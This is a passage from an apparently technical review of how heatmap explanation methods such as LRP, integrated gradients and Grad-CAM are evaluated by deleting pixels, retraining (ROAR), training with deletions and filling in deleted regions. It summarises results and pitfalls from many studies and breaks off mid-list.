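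If the replacement values average zero, the expected drop equals the LRP relevance, and no other pixel ranking can have a higher expected AOPC. Image networks usually take pixel values with the average colour subtracted, which puts zero near mid-grey. Uniform random colours also average to mid-grey, so the noise in the 2015 experiment roughly matched LRP's reference value of zero.

Deep networks are not linear, so this advantage may be small in practice. One result in *MambaLIFT* suggests that matching the reference to the replacement doesn't guarantee a good score. The test replaced pixels with the mean colour, but integrated gradients scored only 0.42 with the mean colour as its reference, compared with 2.54 with random noise.

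On balance, the claim holds for conservation but not for the whole procedure, because the type of deletion and the treatment of signs both suit LRP. The finding is also narrow because it covers only three heatmap methods, two networks and one replacement rule, whereas a later experiment used 40 replacement strategies. Both rival methods dated from 2013, before integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and RISE. However, LRP scored best without any tuning for the test.

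### Different winners for deletion and insertion

Later comparisons included stronger rivals and often measured insertion as well as deletion. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) compared methods on ImageNet, where LRP with the epsilon rule had the best deletion area, 0.014 against 0.044 for RISE (lower is better). LRP's insertion area was only 0.28, against 0.50 for RISE (higher is better). Subtracting deletion from insertion gives about 0.27 for LRP and 0.46 for RISE, so RISE scores higher when the two measures are combined.

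LRP therefore found pixels whose deletion quickly ruined the prediction, but restoring those pixels did less to recover it. This may be because LRP gives each pixel its own value, so its highest-ranked pixels can be scattered across the image. Deleting scattered pixels can disrupt a network, but restoring them on an empty background may not form a recognisable object. RISE averages large smooth masks, so its highest-ranked pixels form connected areas.

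Lee and Millan Arias found the opposite pattern in December 2025. Their method, DynamicLRP, defines LRP rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, so it can explain new types of network without new rules for each. They tested it on VGG16, a convolutional network, by replacing 1,024 pixels at a time with the same pixels from a heavily blurred copy of the image. They compared it with Zennit, an established LRP library, and with two gradient methods, Saliency (the plain gradient) and SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image).

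| Method on VGG16 | Average drop, MoRF (higher is better) | Average drop, LeRF (lower is better) | ABPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicLRP | 2.65 | 0.88 | 1.77 |
| Zennit LRP | 2.72 | 1.02 | 1.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.87 | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| Saliency | 2.58 | 1.85 | 0.73 |
| Random order | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.00 |

In Lee and Millan Arias's comparison, both LRP versions, Zennit and DynamicLRP, beat SmoothGrad on ABPC because they were better at identifying pixels the network didn't need. But SmoothGrad had the largest drop in MoRF order, which is what the AOPC, introduced in 2015, measures. Its lead over random order there was 0.47, compared with 0.32 for Zennit and 0.25 for DynamicLRP.

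The two studies used different networks, replacement rules and comparison methods, so we can't tell which difference reversed the pattern. Still, a claim that LRP "won" a perturbation test means little unless it specifies the direction of deletion.

### Results on transformers

LRP's lead was much larger when Lee and Millan Arias tested ViT-b-16, a vision transformer, deleting four patches of 16 × 16 pixels per step. DynamicLRP and the older AttnLRP both scored an ABPC of 1.46. Integrated gradients scored 0.10, a gradient version of SHAP scored 0.07, and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, scored about zero. This time LRP was ahead in both deletion orders, and its average MoRF drop was 1.78, compared with at most 0.95 for the others.

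Some of this gap may come from how they ranked the patches. Each patch took the value of its most relevant pixel, so a single extreme pixel could put a whole patch at the top of the list. This probably hurts noisy heatmaps most. The paper's text also says the transformer was tested on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, and VGG16 on CIFAR-10, while its table captions have the datasets the other way round. The comparison between methods on each network still stands, but anyone reproducing the numbers would first need to find out which version is correct.

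*From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues, May 2026) applied the AOPC to brain recordings. The researchers explained the predictions of LaBraM, a transformer trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They had fine-tuned the model to tell whether a person was closing, or imagining closing, the left or right fist.

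The usual AOPC doesn't work for this network because it has only one logit, whose sign gives the decision. Removing the evidence for a negative decision makes the logit rise. If it goes from −2 to −0.5, for example, the usual formula records a drop of −1.5 and counts a successful deletion as a failure. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues therefore multiplied each sample's result by the sign of its original logit:

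$$\text{AOPC}_{\text{adapted}} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \operatorname{sign}(f(x)) \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( f(x) - f\!\left(x_{\text{MoRF}}^{(k)}\right) \right) \right\rangle$$

They reversed the ranking in the same way, so that for negative decisions the electrodes with the most negative relevance were deleted first. They deleted ten of the 64 electrodes one at a time, replacing each electrode's signal with the sample's mean value. They also tried a fixed order for all samples, taken from the combined heatmap of the whole test set.

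| Ranking | Adapted AOPC |
|---|---|
| LRP, separate order for each sample | 0.804 |
| LRP, one order for all samples | 0.393 |
| Gradient × Input, separate order for each sample | 0.340 |
| Gradient × Input, one order for all samples | 0.096 |
| Random order | 0.052 |

LRP scored more than twice as high as Gradient × Input. Its separate heatmaps also scored about twice as high as its combined one, so they contained information about individual recordings, not just about which electrodes matter in general. The comparison covers only one other method and the best of five training runs. The 596 test samples came from only about a tenth of the 106 participants, and scores varied a lot between samples, with a standard deviation of 0.86 for LRP.

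A separate experiment gives the heatmaps some further support. The heatmaps had led Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues to suspect that the network relied on signals related to eye movements. When the researchers retrained it without ten electrodes near the suspected area, the median balanced accuracy over 20 runs fell from 0.736 to 0.530, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Because the network learned from the reduced recordings, the drop can't come from unfamiliarity with deleted electrodes.

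### Choosing LRP's rules by pixel flipping

The epsilon and alpha-beta rules each have a parameter to set, and researchers can use different rules in different layers. Many recent versions use the *gamma rule*, which gives extra weight to positive contributions:

$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{a_i \left( w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+ \right)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} \left( w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+ \right)} \, R_j^{(l+1)}$$

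Here $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the earlier neuron with contributions of 6 and −2 and a score of 4, setting γ = 0 gives the inputs shares of 6 and −2, the same as the epsilon rule with ε = 0. With γ = 0.25, the positive contribution grows to 7.5 and the shares become about 5.45 and −1.45. As γ increases further, the shares approach 4 and 0.

The theory doesn't determine which γ is right, so researchers have turned to deletion tests. Within a year of the 2015 experiment, the same five researchers used one in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016), which extends LRP to a type of layer that scales each neuron's output by the activity of its neighbours. They compared two treatments of these layers by the area under the MoRF curve, where lower is better. One ignored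 the scaling, and the other approximated it with a first-order Taylor expansion.

On CIFAR-10, the Taylor treatment lowered the area from 37.10 to 35.47 with the epsilon rule (ε = 0.01) and from 56.13 to 53.82 with the alpha-beta rule. The choice of rule affected the area much more than the treatment did. On ImageNet and MIT Places, the best setting was ε = 1, which the 2015 experiment had not included.

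Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, ran a much larger search. They divided the layers of a VGG-13 network into four groups and tried six values of γ, from 0 to 10, in each. They tested every combination on the original network and on a *canonized* one, in which they had merged the batch normalisation layers into neighbouring layers without changing the function the network computes, for a total of 2 × 6⁴ = 2,592 configurations. They scored each configuration by AOPC and by measures of other qualities, such as how well the heatmap matched the object's location. The best-scoring configuration was different for each measure.

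Canonization alone changed the AOPC of LRP with the alpha-beta rule, raising it from 0.25 to 0.33 on DenseNet-121 and lowering it from 0.29 to 0.20 on EfficientNet-B0. The networks gave the same outputs before and after, so these changes came entirely from how LRP passes relevance through the layers. Both changes are larger than the differences between the three methods that Pahde and colleagues tested on VGG-16, which all scored between 0.35 and 0.39.

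Bermúdez Schettino (2022), in the master's thesis *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, searched for hyperparameters that give high pixel-flipping scores. The experiments used VGG-16 and 50 images of a single class, axolotls, so the best settings may differ for other classes. Bermúdez Schettino also concludes that the choice of evaluation metric has a significant effect.

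Trying many settings and reporting the best score creates a selection effect, because part of that score is luck with the particular images. Testing the chosen setting on new images removes this part. But the setting may also suit the test's replacement rule, patch size or deletion order, and new images don't remove that advantage if the test stays the same. A tuned method also has an advantage over untuned ones.

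*MambaLIFT* (November 2026) handles the first problem well and provides data on the others. The method itself is a close relative of LRP. It explains the difference between the logit for an image and the logit for a reference image, and it uses a version of the gamma rule in convolutional layers. The researchers chose γ for both MambaLIFT and MambaLRP on 1,000 calibration images and then compared the methods on 1,000 different ones. They deleted pixels in steps of 10%, replaced them with the mean colour and measured the ABPC in logits. On the calibration images, the smaller network, VMamba-T, gave these scores:

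| γ | MambaLIFT, noise references | MambaLRP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.79 | 1.89 |
| 0.15 | 4.10 | 3.79 |
| 0.25 | 4.07 | 3.85 |
| 0.30 | 4.07 | 3.84 |
| 0.35 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Integrated gradients scored 2.52 on the same images with noise references. MambaLRP would therefore have done worse than integrated gradients at γ = 0 but much better at γ = 0.25. The exact value of γ hardly mattered above zero, so the important choice was whether to favour positive contributions at all.

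The scores held up on the new images:

| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| Integrated gradients, noise references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| LRP-LN | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, mean-colour reference | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.01 |

MambaLRP scored 3.85 on the calibration images and 3.88 on the new ones, so chance in the selection of images explains little of its score. LRP-LN, another version of LRP, uses a special rule for normalisation layers and the plain proportional rule elsewhere, but it scored below SmoothGrad. The two LRP versions were further apart in score than MambaLRP and any of the gradient methods except Gradient × Input and integrated gradients with the mean-colour reference.

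The tuning was also uneven. The researchers tried 15 combinations of γ and reference for MambaLIFT and five values of γ for MambaLRP, but they did not tune SmoothGrad, LRP-LN or Gradient × Input. They chose the settings under mean-colour replacement, the same rule they used in the main comparison.

They therefore repeated the comparison with blurred replacement, without changing the heatmaps. On VMamba-T, MambaLIFT's lead over the closely related MambaLRP had been 0.28, but it shrank under blur, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.003 to 0.118. On VMamba-B, the lead had been 0.09, and the interval under blur included zero. MambaLIFT's lead over integrated gradients with noise references was much more robust, at roughly 1.2 to 1.3 on VMamba-T and 1.0 to 1.1 on VMamba-B.

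## Distribution shift: lost information or an unfamiliar image

A perturbation curve can fall because deletion removes evidence that the network used, or because it produces an image so unlike the training images that the network's output becomes unreliable. This difference between the training images and the altered test images is an example of *distribution shift*. If a network was trained only on clean photographs, its training doesn't determine how the score should respond to grey holes or squares of coloured noise.

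Unfamiliar images can raise a score as well as lower it. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a digit classifier that classified an image of pure noise with 91% confidence. The paper proposes multiplying the probability for each altered image by an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how closely that image resembles the training data.

Samek and colleagues plotted their curves relative to random deletion. This removes any drop that all deletion orders share. Distribution shift can distort the ranking of heatmap methods only if some heatmaps produce stranger images than others for the same number of deleted pixels.

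### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a new network on the altered images, so that deletions are no longer unfamiliar. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images and compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the mean colour. Make further copies of the data with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
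3. For each copy, train a new network of the same design from random starting weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

A good heatmap should identify the pixels needed to recognise the class, so lower accuracy after removing them indicates a better heatmap. Unlike the AOPC, ROAR gives a result only for a whole data set, not for a single image.

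Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet and on two collections of bird and food photographs. The original ImageNet network classified 76.68% of clean images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.53%. Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 points lost. The images still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use it.

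They then compared random order with several heatmap methods and with a Sobel filter, which marks edges without reference to any network. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that also blocks negative signals at each ReLU. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image, and take the average of their squares and their variance respectively. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keep and retrain, in which the highest-ranked pixels stay and the rest go. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent:

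| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 53.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| Random order | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 71.03 |

With 90% of the pixels removed, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than both random order and the edge filter on all three data sets. With fewer pixels removed, they still did worse than random order, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better at 10%. At these lower levels, guided backpropagation beat the edge filter several times, and the gradient beat it once, on ImageNet. Without retraining, all three methods had appeared to work because accuracy fell quickly.

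LRP was not among the 18 methods in the study. Hooker and colleagues chose methods with available code and clear instructions for ResNet-50, and they warned against treating integrated gradients as representative of other methods that divide the output. Their results are therefore a reason to doubt the kind of test that LRP did well on, but they are not direct evidence about LRP's heatmaps.

The keep test produced the exact opposite ranking in this table. Hooker and colleagues set that test aside because it distinguished poorly between methods, most of which scored within a narrow range. Later work offers two explanations for the reversal, one involving negative heatmap values and the other involving the shape of the deleted area.

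### Whether retraining tests the right network

The most basic objection to ROAR is that the network in step 4 is not the one the heatmap explains. Hooker and colleagues replied that if accuracy drops, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, they argued, either those pixels were uninformative to the original network or other pixels carry the same information.

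The second outcome is the difficult one. Suppose a network recognises a bird by its beak alone, although the feet would do just as well. A faithful heatmap marks the beak. When the beak is removed, a new network learns to use the feet, accuracy stays high, and the faithful heatmap gets a bad ROAR score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this redundancy problem and proposed testing several levels of deletion, expecting accuracy to drop sharply once the last redundant feature is gone. The drop would reveal the redundancy, but a heatmap would still get no credit for marking the feature the original network used.

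Their own artificial data set illustrates the difference between information in the data and information that a model uses. Each example has 16 features, generated by

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the signal that determines the label $y$, and $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are noise. The vector $a$ is zero except in its first four entries, so only four features contain the signal. The vector $d$ spreads the much larger noise $\eta$ over all 16 features. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model by least squares and deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, so the worst ranking looked informative. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and deletion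 reached the informative ones.

They took this as a success for ROAR, and it is one if the aim is to find features that contain the signal. But the fitted model does use the other 12. Up to a constant factor, its weights are

$$w = a - d\,\frac{a \cdot d}{\|d\|^2 + 0.01}$$

The second term is generally not zero for the uninformative features. The model uses them to estimate the shared noise $\eta$ and subtract it from the four features that contain the signal. Deleting them disrupts this cancellation, so the drop without retraining reflects the model's real dependence on them. A retrained model recovers by using the four remaining features to cancel the noise. The ranking that scores worst under ROAR is therefore less wrong about the original model than about the data.

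Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that when a given trained network's output drops, the cause is clearly the tester's replacement of some features. They say that asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different network.

They still think unfamiliar inputs are a problem, for another reason. People expect a heatmap to reflect what the network learned from data. Suppose a language model learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and the tester deletes a word by replacing it with a mask symbol. The model never saw the symbol during this training, so its output for the symbol depends largely on the model's starting point and settings, including the random seed. The tester then measures every word's importance against that arbitrary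 output.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, raise a more technical objection. Suppose that either of two pixels is enough to tell two images apart. A retrained network can still distinguish the images until both pixels are removed, so a heatmap that correctly ranks the more distinctive pixel first gets the same result as one that ranks it second. They also object that ROAR's result changes if the same data are expressed in different coordinates. That seems less serious for heatmaps, which are specifically about pixels.

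ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 altered data sets. Sarpong and Commey note that the computation has mostly limited ROAR to small-scale use, but they consider it one of the more defensible tests because it controls for distribution shift. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a ROAR comparison on CIFAR-10 as a more rigorous check than ordinary deletion.

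### Negative values that survive deletion

Integrated gradients has a careful mathematical justification, so it is surprising that it does worse than chance. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) traces much of this poor performance to negative heatmap values. ROAR deletes pixels from the highest value down, so it deletes those with strongly negative values last. These pixels count against the class, but they can be very informative.

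For example, suppose that 100 pictures of tigers and 40 pictures of cats show stripes. In a tiger picture, the stripes have positive values, so ROAR deletes them. In a cat picture, the stripes are evidence for "tiger", so they have negative values and ROAR keeps them. Deletion therefore raises the chance that a striped picture shows a cat from 29% to 100%, and the retrained network can learn to classify striped pictures as cats. This happens even though the heatmap was right about the stripes in both cases. The extended version of the paper, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), proves that deletion makes such shared features more informative about the class.

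The ImageNet table fits this account. One column keeps only the lowest-ranked 10% of pixels, and the other keeps only the highest-ranked 10%. With integrated gradients, both sets give higher accuracy than a random 10%, as we would expect if the lowest values mark strong counter-evidence. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared have no negative values, so their lowest-ranked pixels are unimportant. Hooker and colleagues had seen a hint of this when they squared the values of the three simple methods. Squaring ranks pixels by size and ignores sign, and it made all three methods slightly better than random order.

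Cai and colleagues repeated ROAR on three small image sets and also found that the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did worse than random. When they kept the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, integrated gradients did best on all three sets. To save time, they then adjusted only the network's final layer instead of retraining the whole network, using 10% of the training data and 10% of the training passes. This is about 100 times faster. Because the earlier layers don't change, the test also stays closer to the network being examined.

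Methods were scored on ImageNet by the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the parts of the image with the highest heatmap values and one for deleting those with the largest absolute values. Integrated gradients scored 21.50 on ResNet-50 but only 3.31 on Swin-T, a transformer. Averaging integrated gradients over noisy inputs raised the score to about 30 on both models.

The explanation of the sign problem is convincing, but the evidence for the new tests is partly circular. Cai and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect integrated gradients to rank first, and they counted its first place as support for the tests. When it failed on the transformer, they blamed the method, not the tests. They also replaced pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may favour it.

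### Scattered pixels and blurry heatmaps

The shape of the deleted area also affects the score. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, ran pixel flipping on ImageNet with VGG-16 and found that deleting pixels at random at first lowered the score faster than deleting them in Grad-CAM's order. The methods that did best on this test were guided backpropagation, deconvolution and the gradient, which all tend to select isolated pixels, whereas Grad-CAM selects connected areas.

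To separate the two influences, they designed a *reference pixel-flipping* experiment. They took sets of the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, out of about 50,000, and deleted pixels at random within each set. This did more damage than deleting the same number of pixels in Grad-CAM's order, although it should have done less because the random selection includes lower-ranked pixels. It also did more damage than random deletion over the whole image. The difference from Grad-CAM's order was largest when about half of the set was gone and the holes were most scattered, and it disappeared as the rest of the set was deleted.

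Both the location of the deleted pixels and their isolation therefore lower the score. Wang and Wang admit that they could not change one without slightly changing the other, but the reversal is hard to explain by location alone. It shows that distribution shift does not affect all heatmaps equally. Subtracting a random baseline can't correct for this, because a random order makes scattered holes while many heatmaps don't. The 9 × 9 squares that Samek and colleagues used reduce the problem because every method deletes the same shape, but the squares can still lie close together or far apart.

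Retraining reverses the bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, used a set of bird photographs to compare two deletion patterns that use no information about the network. When they deleted a random half of the pixels, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy, but when they deleted one random rectangle covering half of the image, it reached only 28%. A retrained network can probably infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing part such as the bird's head.

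Song and colleagues then blurred existing heatmaps slightly before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the network. It still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing filter did so in 74. The same happened with ROAD, a variant of ROAR that fills in removed pixels from their neighbours. Across methods, heatmap smoothness explained 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

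One reply is that blurring might improve a heatmap. It can't add information, but it can average out noise and so rank the pixels more accurately. This reply is less convincing for the random rectangle, which beat random pixels by a wide margin even though it had no information to clean up. Hooker and colleagues had observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Part of these two methods' large lead may therefore come from the shape of the removed regions. This could also explain why VarGrad did worse than random in the keep test, because 10% of the pixels in one clump span less of the picture than 10% scattered across it. Song and colleagues advise reporting a measure of smoothness next to the ROAR score rather than rejecting ROAR.

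### Training once with deletions

The tester can also make altered images familiar by training a single network on data that includes images damaged at random, without using a heatmap, and then run ordinary perturbation curves on that network. This avoids the repeated retraining that ROAR requires, and no heatmap can leak the class through the pattern of holes in the training images.

Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, blacked out random pixels and small squares in about half of the training batches. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 83.5% to 81.5% on food photographs. They then computed heatmaps for the networks trained with and without deletions and measured the ABPC. These are the results for the food photographs:

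| Heatmap | Ordinary training | Training with deletions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad × Input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Gradient × Input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| Integrated gradients, size only | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Gradient, size only | 15.5 | 24.8 |
| Random order | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With ordinary training, SmoothGrad-Squared was the best method, and signed integrated gradients and Gradient × Input were the worst apart from random order. With deletions in training, all three signed methods scored more than twice as high as any unsigned one. The ranking apparently changed because disturbance from the holes had hidden the effect of removing counter-evidence in the ordinary network. Deleting counter-evidence first should raise the network's score. In the LeRF curves, the score rose for the network trained with deletions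 but fell immediately for the ordinary one.

The result also bears on LRP. Brocki and Chung note that Gradient × Input is equivalent to LRP's epsilon rule in ReLU networks such as theirs. The epsilon rule therefore went from 8.7 to 66.0 when only the training changed. Researchers who choose LRP's settings by pixel flipping on ordinary networks may partly be favouring ones that cope with, or exploit, the disturbance. Contrary to ROAR's results, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all beat random order on all three data sets. Brocki and Chung attribute the conflict to ROAR measuring how much information is missing for a new network, rather than how much information the original network relied on.

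Hase and colleagues did something similar for text with BERT, a language model. They added to each training batch a copy of every input with only 5% to 50% of its words left. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six data sets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on inputs with words removed. The training also changed which heatmap method scored better. They compared LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, with Anchors, which searches for a few words that nearly always produce the same prediction. On a data set of sentence pairs, Anchors had the better sufficiency score in the ordinary model (11.9 against 20.0, where lower is better), but LIME had the better score in the model trained with deletions (27.1 against 31.0).

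Training with random deletions may not prepare a network for deletions chosen by a heatmap. Brocki and Chung acknowledge this and suggest adding training against adversarial changes. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) tests this directly for text, by checking statistically whether inputs masked in heatmap order still resemble the model's training data. The masked inputs consistently passed this test after training with random masks, except on a few data sets when every word was masked. They did not consistently pass after ordinary training. The test can detect unfamiliar inputs, but it cannot prove that inputs are familiar.

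In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training leads to better rankings. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on randomly masked inputs, then tested heatmaps by deleting a random part of the highlighted region, never more than was masked in training. To create heatmaps with a known order of quality, they replaced growing shares of one heatmap with noise, from none to all. A good test should rank the noisier versions lower. The table shows how well each test's ranking matched the true order when the test deleted the most relevant pixels, with signs arranged so that 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse.

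| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion without retraining | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, both older tests, plain deletion and ROAR, scored the noisier heatmaps higher. Noise scatters Grad-CAM's connected areas, so the isolation effect that Wang and Wang found may explain why plain deletion failed. It can't explain ROAR's failure, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the shape of the holes revealing the class and possibly to poor convergence in training. On these image sets, all the tests ranked the heatmaps correctly when they deleted the least relevant pixels first (LeRF). The failures occurred when the most relevant pixels were deleted first (MoRF), which is the order the AOPC uses. On sensor recordings of mechanical faults,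 however, MoRF deletion worked and LeRF deletion did poorly.

Training with deletions doesn't fully answer the objection that the test examines a different network. Zheng and colleagues score the heatmaps on a fine-tuned copy, which may rely on different evidence than the original does. Hase and colleagues, like Brocki and Chung, avoid this mismatch by explaining the network they test, but they have to train it with deletions. Neither approach can measure how faithful a heatmap is for a network already in use that wasn't trained to handle deletions.

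## Experiments that vary what replaces a deleted region

Retraining adapts the network to images with deleted regions. The alternative is to keep the network unchanged and fill those regions with something closer to what it saw in training. Researchers who compared fill methods found that the choice can change which heatmap method ranks first.

### What each replacement rule leaves behind

Ideally, deleting a region removes its information without adding any. This is impossible for most networks because they require a value for every pixel, so every replacement rule either adds new information or leaves some of the original.

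| Replacement rule | What fills the region | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | The average colour of the data set | Flat patches with sharp edges |
| Noise | Random colours | A texture that photographs don't have |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the region | The rough shapes and colours of the original |
| Another image | Pixels from a random training image | Realistic content that can be evidence for another class |
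| Classical inpainting | Colours continued from the surrounding pixels | A smooth area, hard to notice if the hole is small |
| Diffusion inpainting | New content that an image generator fits to the surroundings | A realistic picture, which may show the deleted object again or a new one |
| Omission | Nothing, because a vision transformer can process only the remaining patches | No artificial pixels, but gaps in the positions |

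Mean colour, noise and pixels from other images ignore the rest of the picture, while inpainting takes it into account. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, give the theoretical case for inpainting. Let $x_S$ be the regions that remain and $X_{\bar S}$ the unknown content of the deleted ones. If we fill the holes with everything that could plausibly be there, weighted by how likely it is, and average the probability of class $c$, we get

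$$\int p(c \mid x_S, X_{\bar S})\; p(X_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\, dX_{\bar S} = p(c \mid x_S)$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the class given only the remaining regions. Inpainting only approximates this probability, because the generator is imperfect and testers rarely average over many fillings.

Even perfect inpainting can hide a region's importance. Suppose a network recognises dogs by their heads, and we delete the head but leave the body. The inpainting model may draw a new head, since the body makes one likely, and the score stays high even though the network relied on the head. As with ROAR, the result depends partly on what information is in the data, not just on what the network uses.

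### When the outline of the hole reveals the class

Even a filling that contains no information can show where the deleted region is, and that location can reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier that tells whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so the test covers it with a grey patch. A retrained network can then classify the image by which side the patch is on, so accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good heatmap a bad score.

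Their analysis uses mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures in bits how much one quantity tells us about another. $I(A;B \mid D)$ is the same amount when we already know $D$. If $C$ is the class, $M$ is the mask (which pixels the test deleted) and $x'$ is the altered image, then

$$I(x';C) = \underbrace{I(x';C \mid M)}_{\text{surviving pixels}} + \underbrace{I(M;C)}_{\text{mask}} - \underbrace{I(M;C \mid x')}_{\text{hidden by the filling}}$$

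The left-hand side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. A fair test would measure only the contribution of the surviving pixels, but the information in the mask also adds to the left-hand side unless the filling hides the mask.

In the left-or-right example, suppose both sides are equally common and the background gives no clue. The surviving pixels contribute 0 bits and the mask contributes 1. A grey patch hides none of the mask's information, so the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy. An invisible filling would hide the whole bit, so the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits and the network could only guess.

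The masks alone can reveal a lot about the class of a real image. Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks from CIFAR-10 without pixel values, and it classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

To hide the mask, they introduced *noisy linear imputation*, which sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values depend on each other, so a solver finds them all together. A little random noise keeps the network from learning to recognise exact averages. To check that the mask was hidden, they trained a second network to spot the filled pixels. It made almost no mistakes when the pixels had a fixed colour, but many more with noisy linear imputation.

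They then ranked eight heatmap methods, four based on integrated gradients and four on guided backpropagation. The table shows the rank correlation between different versions of the test, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
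| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining hardly changed the rankings any more, Rong and colleagues dropped it and called the resulting test *remove and debias*, or ROAD. Evaluating one heatmap method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with about 65 minutes with ROAR.

They suggest that the leak may have caused much of the earlier disagreement between MoRF and LeRF. The leak can't be the whole explanation, because agreement improved just as much without retraining, and a network that never trained on altered images couldn't have learned what the holes mean. The new filling probably also helps by making the images less strange. Some bias remains, since Song and colleagues could still improve ROAD results just by blurring the heatmaps.

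### Forty replacement strategies, many different winners

Blücher and colleagues tested how far the ranking of heatmap methods depends on the replacement. They used 100 random ImageNet images and combined:

- five fillings: mean colour, pixels from a training image, a colour drawn from the image itself, classical inpainting and diffusion inpainting
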